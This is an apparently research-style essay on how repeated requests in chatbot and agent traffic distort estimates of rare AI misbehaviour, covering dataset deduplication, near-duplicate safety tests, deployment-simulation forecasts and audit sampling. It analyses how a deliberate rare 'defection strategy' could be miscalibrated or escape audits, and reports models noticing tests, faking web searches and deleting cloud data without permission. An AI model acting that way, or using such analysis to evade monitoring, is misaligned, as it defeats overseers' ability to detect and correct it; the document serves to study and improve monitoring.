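The first step removed all exact repetition, so "weather" appears at most once in the final stream, though millions of people may search for it. Any remaining repetition is between different wordings of a question. The second step removed rare queries, which would have added singletons, and the third favoured popular subjects. Some of these choices raise the share of singletons and others lower it, so the 30% can't be applied to live search traffic, let alone to chatbot traffic.

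The random order also removes any information about timing. In a real log, many people might ask about an election result within an hour and then stop, but in the shuffled stream those queries would be spread evenly throughout. The classes may also be too broad, since Cui and colleagues found that the benchmark's labels were more generous than human reviewers' judgments.

The original Bing data are better evidence of long-run repetition, even without the counts. Each of the 10.4 million queries had to come from many different people in exactly the same words to be included. That is a very large number of recurring questions, even though the data exclude every query that led to other pages.

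Gill and colleagues cite earlier research that found about 33% of search queries to be resubmissions. That figure covers a whole population of users, so it is not directly comparable to the 31% from their own study, which counts only similar queries by the same person. A chatbot with many users would have repetition between people on top of the 31%.

Search queries are also only a few words long and usually arrive without earlier conversation. They are a reasonable guide to short factual questions put to a chatbot, but a poor guide to requests that contain someone's draft letter or a file of code.

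### What this implies for whole requests

In chat, exact duplicates are most likely at the start of a conversation, when the request consists of a system prompt and a short first message. Later requests also contain the model's earlier answers, which soon differ even if two people type the same messages, so their requests no longer match. The main exception is when a user asks for a new answer to the same message, which can happen at any point in the conversation and sends an identical request. The Alibaba and Chutes figures don't separate these retries from other reuse.

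Programmatic traffic is much harder to generalise about. The evidence suggests that templates are very common, but the number of exact duplicates depends on the data that fill them. A program that classifies customer reviews will send many identical requests if hundreds of customers write only "Great product", while one that summarises medical records will send almost none unless it retries after an error. Because a few users send most of the requests, one user with a repetitive task could change the duplicate rate for an entire service.

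Long agent sessions probably have the fewest exact duplicates, despite their high cache hit rates. Each request in a session is longer than the one before, and sessions that begin alike soon diverge as the agents take different actions and receive different results. The first request in a session is the most likely to be duplicated, for example when a scheduled job starts every night with the same instructions and no date in its system prompt.

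None of these studies reports what share of full requests at a major provider exactly matches an earlier request, and no such figure seems to be public. Providers may not routinely count these matches themselves. *SharedRequest* (2026), a proposal for using language models without revealing private details, says that commercial services might not merge identical prompts by default. If they don't, the model generates a new answer for each copy, and no step in the process requires anyone to notice that it is a copy.

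An exact-duplicate rate would be fairly easy to calculate. In Alibaba's records, two requests with the same length and the same sequence of hashes are almost certainly identical, and the company has released a sample of its data. Counting such pairs would give the rate without revealing what anyone wrote. The count would be most useful if it covered several weeks, reported chat, programmatic traffic and agents separately, and listed immediate retries on their own.

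## What cleaned datasets and safety tests leave out

Researchers outside the AI companies usually work with published datasets or ready-made safety tests rather than live traffic. People who prepare datasets often delete repeated prompts, and safety tests contain the requests their developers chose to write, so the number of times a request appears in either is a poor measure of how often users send it.

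### Why dataset builders remove duplicates

Developers remove repeated text from datasets mostly because of its effect on training. A model trained on the same passage many times is more likely to memorise it and reproduce it word for word, which is a problem if the passage contains a phone number or a copyrighted story.

Repeats can also spoil a test. Builders commonly set aside a random part of a dataset, say a tenth, to test a model trained on the rest. If a prompt occurs 50 times, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one copy lands in the test part, and most of the others will be in the training part. The model can then get that item right by recalling it. Repeats also waste people's time if they have to read and label every prompt.

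These are good reasons, but the cleaned dataset no longer shows how often each request occurred. Chatbot Arena's deduplicated public releases have this problem. Suppose deduplication shrinks 1,000 prompts to 800, roughly the proportion that Singh and colleagues found in Cohere's records from the site. From the remaining 800, a reader can't tell whether the 200 deleted prompts were second copies of 200 different questions or all copies of one question that visitors asked 201 times.

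Suppose a model answers one question badly and every other question well. If the bad answers are to the question that visitors asked 201 times, they make up 20.1% of all answers. In the cleaned dataset, the same question is one prompt in 800, or 0.125%.

Deduplication also removes the answers to the extra copies of a request, so a monitor can't compare the different answers to that request. It also removes the copies' arrival times, which might have shown that a user was retrying.

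Publishers could avoid much of this loss by listing each distinct prompt once, with a count beside it. Anyone training a model would still get unique prompts, and anyone estimating a rate could weight each prompt by its count. A researcher who wants to know how many different requests a model fails on, for example, doesn't need the counts and is better off with a cleaned dataset than with a log full of one template.

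### Near-identical items in safety tests

AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests that models ought to refuse, contains many repeats despite being small and carefully chosen. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) scored the similarity of every pair of requests. At a threshold of 0.95, over 45% of the requests were near-identical to at least one other. Even at 0.99, where matches are almost exact copies, over 11% were.

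At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench's requests were unique. There is no agreed threshold for near-duplicates, so Golchin and Wetter ran the same comparison on an equally large sample of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Nearly 94% of the GSM8K problems were unique. HarmBench, another common safety test, was much less repetitive than AdvBench. At 0.85, 16% of its requests had a near-duplicate, compared with 3.5% in a GSM8K sample of the same size.

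AdvBench has more different requests than the 57 that make up the 11%, because the other 460 or so fall into groups of similar requests, and each group adds at least one. The comparison with GSM8K may also exaggerate the problem. GSM8K problems are little stories with their own characters and numbers, while AdvBench requests are short and often share stock phrases, so two different requests can look alike. This is less of a concern at similarities of 0.95 and above.

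Golchin and Wetter argue that duplicates make a model look safer than it is. Suppose that eight of the ten requests in a test are versions of the same request for help with identity theft, and the other two each have a different harmful aim. A model that refuses the eight and complies with the two passes 80% of the test, though it fails on two of the three harmful aims. If it instead complies with the eight and refuses the two, the test makes it look less safe than it is. AdvBench is more likely to overstate safety, because its stock phrases are blatant and models learn to refuse them.

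A newer test has a milder version of the problem. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how useful the answers of 12 commercial models would be to someone planning chemical or biological harm. The researchers took 200 queries from existing benchmarks and found that they amounted to 162 distinct ones. The repeats were in ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory procedures. The researchers corrected for them by dividing each query's weight by the number of queries in its group of similar queries, so a group of four counted as one.

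The correction barely changed the ranking of the models (rank correlation 0.99). Every model had received the same queries, so the repeats probably shifted all their averages in a similar way. The loss of precision is also modest, since a standard error based on 162 independent queries is about 11% larger than one based on 200. The figure of 162 is right only if the extra copies add no information, which requires a model to respond to every version of a query in the same way.

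### Repetition from users and repetition from test authors

Two collections with the same share of duplicates may need opposite treatment. If 1,000 people send a chatbot the same greeting, deleting 999 copies makes the log a worse record of how people use the chatbot. But no users sent the near-identical requests in AdvBench. Their number depends only on how the test was written, so deleting the extras, or giving them less weight, makes the test's result more accurate.

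Some collections of real conversations are also shaped by research or testing. Chatbot Arena's log of real use includes scripted questions sent by Singh and colleagues, and the number of these questions reflects the needs of a research project. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which Williams and colleagues used for comparison, are real conversations that OpenAI selected because a model had misbehaved in them. A request could appear often in that set because many users send it or because it often leads the model to misbehave.

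To estimate how often a model will misbehave in use, researchers need a sample in which each request appears about as often as users send it. OpenAI's deployment simulation uses such a sample.

### How deployment simulation works

The method uses conversations with an existing model to predict how a new one will behave. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. They pick user messages uniformly at random from recent traffic, so that every eligible message has the same chance of selection. They keep the conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
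2. The new model writes the next answer, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live service.
3. An automated audit searches the answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. An AI grader counts the known kinds, and the resulting rates are the forecast.
5. After the release, the same grader examines real traffic from the new model, and the researchers compare the two sets of rates.

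The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The grader checked for 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as harassment, and the other nine included inventing facts and lying about a tool's results.

The simulation replaces only one answer per conversation, so the new model continues from earlier answers that an older model wrote. In preliminary tests, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

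Another advantage of real conversations is that models rarely mistake them for tests. This matters for deliberate misbehaviour because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. When asked directly, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real traffic. For traditional tests, the figure was about 99% or higher.

### Does the sample keep repeated requests?

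Uniform sampling should preserve repetition. If 3% of all messages are greetings, about 3% of the sampled messages will be greetings too, unless someone deletes duplicates afterwards. Williams and colleagues do not list duplicates among the data they excluded, which were temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding tool Codex and programs that call the models directly.

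A companion study offers more direct evidence. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) applied the same method to about 100,000 random conversations from WildChat. They report that 3% of these, or about 3,000, consisted of a single message that only greeted the model. Because people say hello in a limited number of ways, many of these messages must be duplicates, and removing the duplicates would have left far fewer.

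Repeated requests therefore probably stayed in the ChatGPT sample as well. However, the sample excludes the programs that probably send most templated requests, so it represents repetition only in ordinary chat. The researchers also removed identifying information automatically. If this replaced names with a standard placeholder, some messages that originally differed would now match.

Like the public chat logs, the sample is too small to show how many copies of a rare request the full traffic contains. But on average, each request appears in the sample in proportion to its frequency in the full traffic, which is enough for estimating a rate of misbehaviour.

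### How accurate the forecasts were

Across 60 forecasts (20 behaviours in each of three models), the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where going from 1 to 10 cases per 100,000 counts as much as going from 10 to 100. OpenAI's shorter account gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000, an error of that size would mean a forecast of 15 or about 7.

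The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some behaviours are much more common than others. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in 322 of every 100,000 answers, while its reasoning mentioned being in a test in about two of every 100,000. Any forecast that gets such large differences roughly right will have a high correlation. On the published rates for GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation has a correlation of about 0.88, and a forecast that reuses the rates from GPT-5.2 has one of 0.87.

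Williams and colleagues had preregistered a comparison between the simulation and this simple forecast, and the simulation did not beat it. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The score measured how surprising the observed number of cases would be if the forecast were correct, and common behaviours influenced it most.

The simulation predicted 127 cases of fabricated facts per 100,000, while GPT-5.2's rate had been 268, much closer to the actual 322. If fabricated facts were excluded, the simulation would have had the better average score.

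Reusing old rates works well when little has changed. Nine behaviours changed by less than a factor of 1.5 between the two models, and the simulation was closer than the old rates on only three. On the 11 that changed more, it was closer on eight. This is encouraging because developers most need warning of large changes, but it comes from a descriptive breakdown of the results, not the registered test.

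Among harmful-content rates that changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the Challenging Prompts. Selected prompts can show that a model still fails on difficult cases without showing whether users will encounter more or fewer failures.

### The error on calculator hacking

The least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but real traffic had 35.2, about 21 times as many.

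To trace such errors, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Those conversations had the right mix of requests, so any difference from the real rates came from the simulated environment or from chance. They then compared the results with those from GPT-5.2's conversations to measure the effect of using older requests. The environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the biggest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

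A sample can contain every request in the right proportion, duplicates included, and still give a badly wrong rate of misbehaviour if the model's tools work differently in the simulation.

The mix of requests matters too, though it had less effect here. Misbehaviour rates often varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Changes in the system prompt may explain some of this variation, but the requests also change over time, probably including the ones that repeat. Williams and colleagues now think the most recent conversations may be a better basis for forecasts than the longer periods they used.

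### Using WildChat instead of private traffic

Outside researchers can't sample ChatGPT's traffic, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat. The mean error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI data. This is a fairly small loss of accuracy, given that the conversations are from 2023 and 2024, when people were using much older models.

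Repetition may explain part of the difference. The largest template that Naous and colleagues found makes up 8% to 10% of the collection, so a random sample of 100,000 would contain about 8,000 to 10,000 copies of it. If a model handled that template badly, the measured rate for the whole sample would rise. The higher rate would be correct for WildChat, but today's ChatGPT users may hardly ever send the template.

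Tools and long tasks are rare in WildChat, and Sheahan and Carroll found that errors on six behaviours connected with them were about 37 times as large as errors on the other behaviours. They also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four AI companies. Because all the models answered the same prompts, heavy repetition matters less for ranking them than for predicting how often each will misbehave in use.

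### Later use in system cards

OpenAI used the method again in July 2026, before it released GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes another uniform sample, drawn from ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5. It again mentions exclusions but not the removal of duplicates. One forecast was 8.6 cases of harassment per 100,000 answers. An audit of the simulated answers found no new kind of misaligned behaviour.

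The median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. These figures compare a simulation of GPT-5.5 with real traffic from the same model, so they measure how realistic the simulation was, not how well it predicted a new release. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed its procedure too much. The GPT-5.4 study is therefore better evidence of how accurate a real forecast is.

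To test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated coding work by its own employees. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 34 cases of serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without permission, in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. OpenAI used only tasks that involved a tool and whose files it could restore, so they are not a uniform sample of everything employees asked for. Some tasks may also have come from the same recurring job, so the 34 cases may not all be independent.

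Astra's reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. Basing simulated tasks on real requests therefore does not guarantee that a model will treat them as real. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious cases than Sol.

### Failures too rare for a simulation

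Williams and colleagues expect a simulation of one million conversations to miss a once-in-ten-million failure. Researchers could generate several answers to each request to try to catch such failures, but whether this helps depends on the pattern of misbehaviour.

Suppose testers regenerate the answer in each of a million conversations ten times. If each answer has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of failure, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure among the ten million answers. But if the failure always follows one particular request, which makes up one in ten million of all requests, the chance stays at 9.5% however many times they regenerate the answers, because that request is probably not in the sample.

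Williams and colleagues suggest choosing more of the conversations in which misbehaviour is likely, then correcting for this when calculating the rate. The correction requires researchers to know how much more likely each conversation was to be chosen. The method would still miss a failure that appears only when people use a new model in ways that the old conversations don't include.

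## How repetition changes the rate of rare misbehaviour

When requests to a service repeat, the actual rate of a rare defection strategy may differ from its intended rate, depending on whether the model defects at random on each answer or always on the same requests.

### Two patterns of misbehaviour

In the first pattern, per-request chance, every request has the same small probability p of leading to misbehaviour, independently of all the others, even if it repeats an earlier request. If 1,000 people send the same message and p is one in 10,000, the expected number of bad answers is 0.1, and more than one is very unlikely.

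In the second pattern, input-determined misbehaviour, the content of a request determines whether the model misbehaves, so either all exact duplicates of a request trigger misbehaviour or none do. If p is again one in 10,000, the 1,000 people will almost certainly all get good answers, but there is a one in 10,000 chance that they will all get bad ones.

Both patterns describe only what a monitor would count and leave open how the behaviour comes about. Jones and colleagues allow for something similar when they relate a query's elicitation probability to what happens in use. Depending on the setup, a query may produce the behaviour at random with that probability, or whenever the probability is above a threshold. The threshold version applies when software always picks the model's most probable answer. On a question with two options, the model then always chooses the harmful option if the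 system prompt raises its probability to 51%, and never chooses it at 49%.

### The same average with a different spread

Suppose that request i occurs n_i times and that there are N requests in all, so the n_i add up to N.

Under per-request chance, each answer counts as one if it is bad and zero if it is good. Its average is p and its variance is p(1 − p). The answers are independent, so their variances add up, and the number of bad answers has

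mean Np and variance Np(1 − p).

Under input-determined misbehaviour, request i contributes n_i bad answers with probability p and none otherwise. Its average contribution is n_i × p, and these again add up to Np. But multiplying a quantity by n_i multiplies its variance by n_i squared, so the total has

mean Np and variance p(1 − p)Σn_i².

If no request repeats, every n_i is 1 and the two variances are equal. When requests repeat, the second variance is larger, and a few very popular requests can account for most of it because each n_i is squared.

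The equal averages depend on popular requests being as likely to be affected as rare ones, which may not be true. The most common messages include greetings, which may offer less scope for harm than a request to edit a company's code. If the model never misbehaved on popular requests, the average rate would fall below p and repetition would add no spread.

### A million requests

Suppose a service answers a million requests. Of these, 800,000 occur once, and the other 200,000 are 200 distinct requests sent 1,000 times each. If p is one in 10,000, both patterns produce 100 bad answers on average.

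Under per-request chance, repetition makes no difference, and the standard deviation is about 10, as it would be for a million different requests.

Under input-determined misbehaviour, the variance is p(1 − p)Σn_i². Here Σn_i² is 800,000 × 1² + 200 × 1,000², or 200,800,000, so the variance is about 20,000 and the standard deviation is about 142. The 200 popular requests contribute more than 99% of the variance.

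A standard deviation larger than the average is a warning that the count does not follow a bell curve, since it can't go below zero. It has two quite different typical outcomes:

- About 98% of the time, the model misbehaves on none of the 200 popular requests. The probability is (1 − 1/10,000)^200. All the bad answers then come from requests that occur once, and the count is near 80, usually between 62 and 98.
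- About 2% of the time, the model misbehaves on at least one popular request. That request alone produces 1,000 bad answers, for a total of around 1,080. Two or more popular requests are affected only about once in 5,000 cases.

The average is still 100, because a 2% chance of an extra 1,000 cases adds 20 to the usual 80. But the actual count is rarely close to 100. The chance that it falls between 80 and 120 is about 50%, down from about 95% when misbehaviour is decided by chance separately for each request.

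*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from generating different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. In the example, per-request chance has only prediction noise and input-determined misbehaviour has only data noise. If someone replayed the same million requests, the count would change by about 10 from one replay to the next under the first pattern and not at all under the second. The figure of 142 therefore measures the uncertainty of someone who knows the traffic and the intended rate but not which requests trigger misbehaviour.

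### Behaviour between the two patterns

A model might misbehave on only some copies of a request, but still far more often than it does on other requests. The within-request correlation ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two copies of the same request. It is 0 if the model misbehaves independently with the same probability on every request, and 1 if the input determines whether it misbehaves.

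For a rare behaviour, ρ is approximately the chance that a second copy of a request gets a bad answer if the first copy did. The exact chance is p + ρ(1 − p), which is very close to ρ when p is tiny. If the correlation is 0.1 and one copy gets a bad answer, another copy will also get one about one time in ten.

The variance of the count has two parts. The N answers each contribute p(1 − p). Each ordered pair of copies of the same request also contributes a covariance of ρp(1 − p). A request that occurs n_i times has n_i(n_i − 1) such pairs, and over all requests these add up to Σn_i² − N. The total is

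p(1 − p)[N + ρ(Σn_i² − N)].

Setting ρ to 0 or 1 gives back the two earlier variances.

In the million-request example, a correlation ρ of only 0.005 doubles the variance. The standard deviation is about 46 when ρ is 0.1 and about 100 when ρ is 0.5.

ρ is about 0.1 if, for example, one distinct request in 1,000 is susceptible and each copy of a susceptible request has a 10% chance of a bad answer. The overall rate is still one in 10,000. The chance that at least one of the 200 popular requests is susceptible is now 18%, and each susceptible one adds about 100 cases. An overshoot is therefore more likely than under the pure input-determined pattern, but much smaller.

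### The effective number of requests

Survey statisticians solved this problem long ago, because they often interview several people from the same village. People in one village tend to give similar answers, so ten interviews there provide less information than ten interviews in ten different villages. Copies of the same request are like people from the same village.

The ratio of the actual variance to the variance with independent answers is known as the design effect. Leslie Kish, who introduced the term, proposed a formula for it on intuitive grounds. Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999), in *A model based justification of Kish’s formula for design effects*, later derived a version from an explicit model, in which every observation has the same variance, two observations from one cluster have correlation ρ, and those from different clusters have none. When all observations have equal weight,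 the design effect is

1 + ρ(b* − 1), where b* = Σn_i²/N.

Multiplying this by Np(1 − p) gives the variance formula above.

The quantity b* is an average cluster size in which large clusters count for more. *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, a handbook chapter on household surveys by Kalton, Brick and Lê, gives an example with clusters of 10, 10, 20, 20 and 40 households. The ordinary average is 20, but the weighted average is 26. With a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 2.25, which the ordinary average would understate as 1.95.

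In the million-request example, the 800,200 distinct requests have an average of 1.25 copies each. But a request picked at random from the traffic has a 20% chance of being one with 1,000 copies, so b* is 200.8. Reporting only the average number of copies would hide almost the whole effect.

Kalton and colleagues also define the effective sample size, which is the actual size divided by the design effect. Applied to traffic, this is the effective number of requests, meaning the number of independent requests that would give the same precision. When ρ is 1, it equals

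N²/Σn_i².

In the example, the effective number of requests is about 4,980. When misbehaviour is input-determined, a million requests therefore give no more precise an estimate of the rate than 4,980 independent ones would, even though 800,200 of them are distinct. On average, 4,980 independent requests would contain about 0.5 cases of misbehaviour, which is why the realised rate is so unreliable. When ρ is 0.1, the effective number rises to about 48,000.

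In most surveys, ρ is small. Kalton and colleagues give values near zero for age and sex, and between 0.03 and 0.05 for some other characteristics. But ρ is much higher for one of their other examples, access to a clinic in the village, because either everyone in a village has it or no one does. Input-determined misbehaviour is similar, because either every copy of a request triggers it or none does.

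### How consistently models treat the same request

Repeated tests show that a model's treatment of a request depends heavily on the request's content, but also partly on chance. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 programming problems under two prompts, with five runs for each combination. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of problems. After they excluded two models with inconsistent settings, the correlation between runs of the same problem ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.744.

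That median implies a design effect of almost 4 for five runs per problem. A margin of error that treats the runs as independent would then be about half as wide as it should be for predicting performance on new problems. Zhou and colleagues checked this by resampling the problems and the runs, and found that the margin should be 2.05 times as wide.

These correlations should not be applied directly to rare misbehaviour. Zhou and colleagues set the temperature to 0.3 for most models, which limits randomness, and many of the problems were either easy or very hard for a given model. Failing a programming problem is also a common mistake rather than a rare deliberate act. Still, the study shows that a high correlation is normal for some behaviour and provides a way to measure it for others.

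Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each prompt 20 times, with five random seeds (numbers that fix the random draws) at each of four temperatures. An AI judge labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model.

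Instability varied widely by type of request. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of requests for copyrighted text were unstable by Larsen's measure, compared with none of the 15 prompts about self-harm. Chance therefore affects the outcome much more for some requests than for others, which fits neither pure pattern.

Even at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable token, between 5% and 12% of the prompts changed label when the identical text was repeated. Larsen attributes this to tiny differences in how graphics processors round numbers, and to inconsistency in the judge.

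Larsen's stable prompts could still have a small chance of producing misbehaviour on each request. Even a prompt with a 5% chance of getting a different label each time would get 20 matching labels about 36% of the time.

Research on rare behaviour gives conflicting evidence about the size of the correlation, ρ. Jones and colleagues found that much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, which suggests that ρ is substantial. They also found that many low-risk queries can add up to a high total risk, which suggests that it is low. No one has measured ρ for deliberate misbehaviour at a rate like one in 10,000, so any value used for it is an assumption.

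### A steady rate in tests and an unsteady one in use

If researchers measure the misbehaviour rate on a cleaned corpus with one copy of each of the 800,200 distinct requests, both patterns give about 80 bad answers, with a standard deviation of about 9. The rate appears to be one in 10,000, give or take about 10%, and looks well calibrated.

The same model then answers the full million requests. If chance decides separately on each request whether the model misbehaves, the rate stays close to one in 10,000. If the input decides, the rate is usually about 0.8 in 10,000 and occasionally 10.8 in 10,000 or more. A rate that looks steady on a corpus without duplicates can therefore be badly calibrated in live traffic, but only if the content of requests strongly influences whether the model misbehaves.

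More traffic doesn't solve the problem if the same requests stay popular. With ten times as many requests in the same proportions, 8 million requests would occur once and each of the 200 popular ones would occur 10,000 times. The effective number of requests would rise only from about 4,980 to about 4,998. If misbehaviour occurred by chance on each request, the standard deviation would fall from 10% of the average to about 3%, but if the input determined whether the model misbehaved, it would stay at about 140%.

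The error would also persist. If the model misbehaves on none of the popular requests this week, it will misbehave on none of them next week either, and the measured rate will stay about 20% too low. The rate could then jump when a new request becomes popular, and an operator might mistake this change in traffic for a change in the model.

### Do whole requests repeat exactly?

This argument holds only if the copies match in everything the behaviour depends on. Such matches may be rare even when people type the same words, because live requests contain details that differ between users and over time.

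Service documentation partly supports this objection. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude apps give the model the current date at the start of every conversation. The Claude Opus 5 prompt, published in Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), has a placeholder for the date and time. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) state that memory, which keeps details about a user from earlier chats, is on by default for individual plans.

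Coding agents add still more detail. Anthropic explains that a session in Claude Code, its coding tool, opens with the working directory, the operating system version, other facts about the user's machine and a snapshot of recent changes to the project. Two sessions can start identically only if they are in the same directory.

Even a date in the request can weaken the effect considerably. Suppose the million requests arrive evenly over ten days and the behaviour depends on every character of the request. Each popular request then becomes ten different requests with 100 copies each, and the standard deviation under input-determined misbehaviour falls from 142 to about 46. If the system prompt includes the exact minute, most of the remaining groups of identical requests will split up as well.

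Programs that call a model directly are less likely to have this protection. Anthropic says that updates to its apps' system prompts do not apply to these calls, so the requests may not contain a date unless the developer adds one. OpenAI's guide to prompt caching recommends putting any timestamps or user-specific content at the end of the instructions or in later messages. This helps the cache, but the requests still differ.

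Differences in the text of requests matter only if they influence the behaviour. If misbehaviour depends on the user's question and not on the date, requests that differ only in the date will either all trigger it or all fail to. Groups of requests that produce the same behaviour can therefore be larger than groups of exact duplicates. If the behaviour depended only on the fixed instruction in a template, either every request made from that template would trigger it or none would.

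Counting exact duplicates could overstate or understate the effect of repetition. The count is a useful reference point, but to find the real spread, a monitor would need to know which parts of a request influence the behaviour.

### How uneven popularity has to be

Repetition has little effect if it is spread across many different requests. Throughout the table, 800,000 requests occur once, and only the pattern of repetition in the other 200,000 changes. The figures are for input-determined misbehaviour with p set at one in 10,000, so the average number of misbehaviours is always 100.

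| Source of the 200,000 repeated requests | Effective number of requests | Standard deviation | Chance that at least one repeated request is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 requests sent twice | 833,000 | 11 | Over 99.9% |
| 20,000 requests sent 10 times | 357,000 | 17 | 86% |
| 2,000 requests sent 100 times | 48,000 | 46 | 18% |
| 200 requests sent 1,000 times | 4,980 | 142 | 2% |
| 2 requests sent 100,000 times | 50 | 1,414 | 0.02% |

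In every row, 20% of the traffic consists of requests that occur more than once. These repeats barely change the standard deviation in the first row but multiply it by more than 100 in the last. Working out how badly calibrated a strategy would be therefore requires the number of copies of the most popular requests, as well as a duplicate rate such as the 20% from Chatbot Arena. Few of the studies of chat logs and live services report that number.

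When the input determines whether the model misbehaves, a single request that makes up a share s of all traffic limits the effective number to at most 1/s², however many requests the service handles. For a request that makes up 1% of traffic, the limit is 10,000.

Some unevenness is likely, given how often greetings recur in public logs. But the case for it is strong only for short opening messages, and weak for long conversations and agent sessions.

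In the last row of the table, the standard deviation is 1,414, yet the count would be near 80 in 9,998 cases out of 10,000. Extreme concentration makes a large error worse but less likely. For most purposes, the probability and size of an overshoot are more informative than the standard deviation.

### Does the strategy need a precise rate?

Poor calibration is a problem for a rare defection strategy only if its success depends on the rate. In the main example, a strategy intended to produce 100 bad answers will most likely produce about 80. That shortfall seems unlikely to matter for any purpose. OpenAI's forecasts of ordinary misbehaviour rates were useful despite a larger typical error, a factor of 1.5.

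Some strategies might not depend on a rate. If a single bad answer could do the intended harm, the two patterns would be almost equivalent, because the 800,000 requests that occur once make at least one bad answer practically certain under either. There is also no evidence that a model acting on its own would aim for a particular rate. In the experiments on low-probability actions, the researchers supplied the target rate.

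The argument is stronger for a strategy that depends on keeping misbehaviour below some limit. If the input determines whether the model misbehaves, there is a 2% risk that it will misbehave about eleven times as often as intended. How serious that risk is depends on what happens when the limit is passed, which the variance formulas don't cover.

The overshoot matters to the service and its users whether or not the model had a precise rate in mind. An average of 100 bad answers could mean that about 100 people with unrelated requests each get one, or that there is a small chance that 1,000 people with the same request all get one. An operator who planned only for the average would be unprepared for the second case.

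## What an audit sample can detect

In the million-request example, 800,000 requests occur once and 200 others occur 1,000 times each. Suppose a safety team picks 30,000 of the million at random and reads the answers. About 24,000 of the answers are to requests that occur once. The other 6,000 are to the 200 popular requests, roughly 30 for each, so the sample contains about 24,200 distinct requests.

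### The chance of finding a case

Let p, the intended rate, again be one in 10,000. Under per-request chance, answers are independent even when requests repeat, so the chance of finding at least one bad answer among the 30,000 is 95%.

Under input-determined misbehaviour, the first answer to a popular request reveals as much as all 30. The chance of finding a case then depends on the number D of distinct requests in the sample:

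1 − (1 − p)^D.

With D at 24,200, this is about 91%.

The 91% is an average over the different sets of requests that could trigger misbehaviour. Usually none of the popular requests trigger it, which leaves slightly fewer bad answers than average. In the 2% of cases where one does, the sample will contain about 30 of its 1,000 bad answers, so the team is almost certain to see some. This large overshoot is the worst outcome for users, but it is also the easiest to detect.

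The chance of detection drops only slightly, from 95% to 91%, because just 20% of the traffic repeats. It would drop to 78% if a few very popular requests made up half of the traffic, to 45% if they made up 80%, and to 26% if they made up 90%.

How the repeated traffic is divided among different requests hardly affects detection. The audit would have a 92.5% chance of finding a case if the 200,000 repeated requests were 2,000 different ones sent 100 times each, and a 91% chance if they were two requests sent 100,000 times each. The standard deviation of the number of bad answers is about thirty times larger in the second situation, so an audit can still be likely to find a case when the traffic makes the rate very unpredictable.

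A clean audit also remains good evidence about the traffic it came from. If a share q of the million answers is bad, a random sample of 30,000 misses them all with probability about (1 − q)^30,000, whether the bad answers went to one request or to many. By the rule of three, a clean result puts q below about one in 10,000. If the input determines misbehaviour, the limit on the intended rate p is weaker, at 3/24,200, or about one in 8,000.

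These figures assume that the team recognises every bad answer. If it overlooks half of them at random, the chance of detection falls to 78% under per-request chance and to about 70% under input-determined misbehaviour. Repetition helps a little, because a team that overlooks one bad answer to a popular request has about 29 more chances to notice the problem. It helps much less if the team overlooks all 30 for the same reason.

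### Which requests to read

The team could instead list the 800,200 distinct requests and sample 30,000 of them, reading one answer to each. This would cover more content, but the sample would include only seven or eight of the 200 popular requests. If the team knows how often each request occurs, it could read one answer to every popular request and use the rest of its effort on the others.

| Sample of 30,000 answers | Distinct requests covered | Popular requests covered | Chance of finding a case if the input decides | Chance of including a given popular request |
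|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests as they arrive | About 24,200 | All 200 | 91% | Over 99.9% |
| Distinct requests, chosen at random | 30,000 | 7 or 8 | 95% | 3.7% |
| All 200 popular requests and 29,800 others | 30,000 | All 200 | 95% | 100% |

If chance decides on each request, all three samples have a 95% chance of containing a bad answer.

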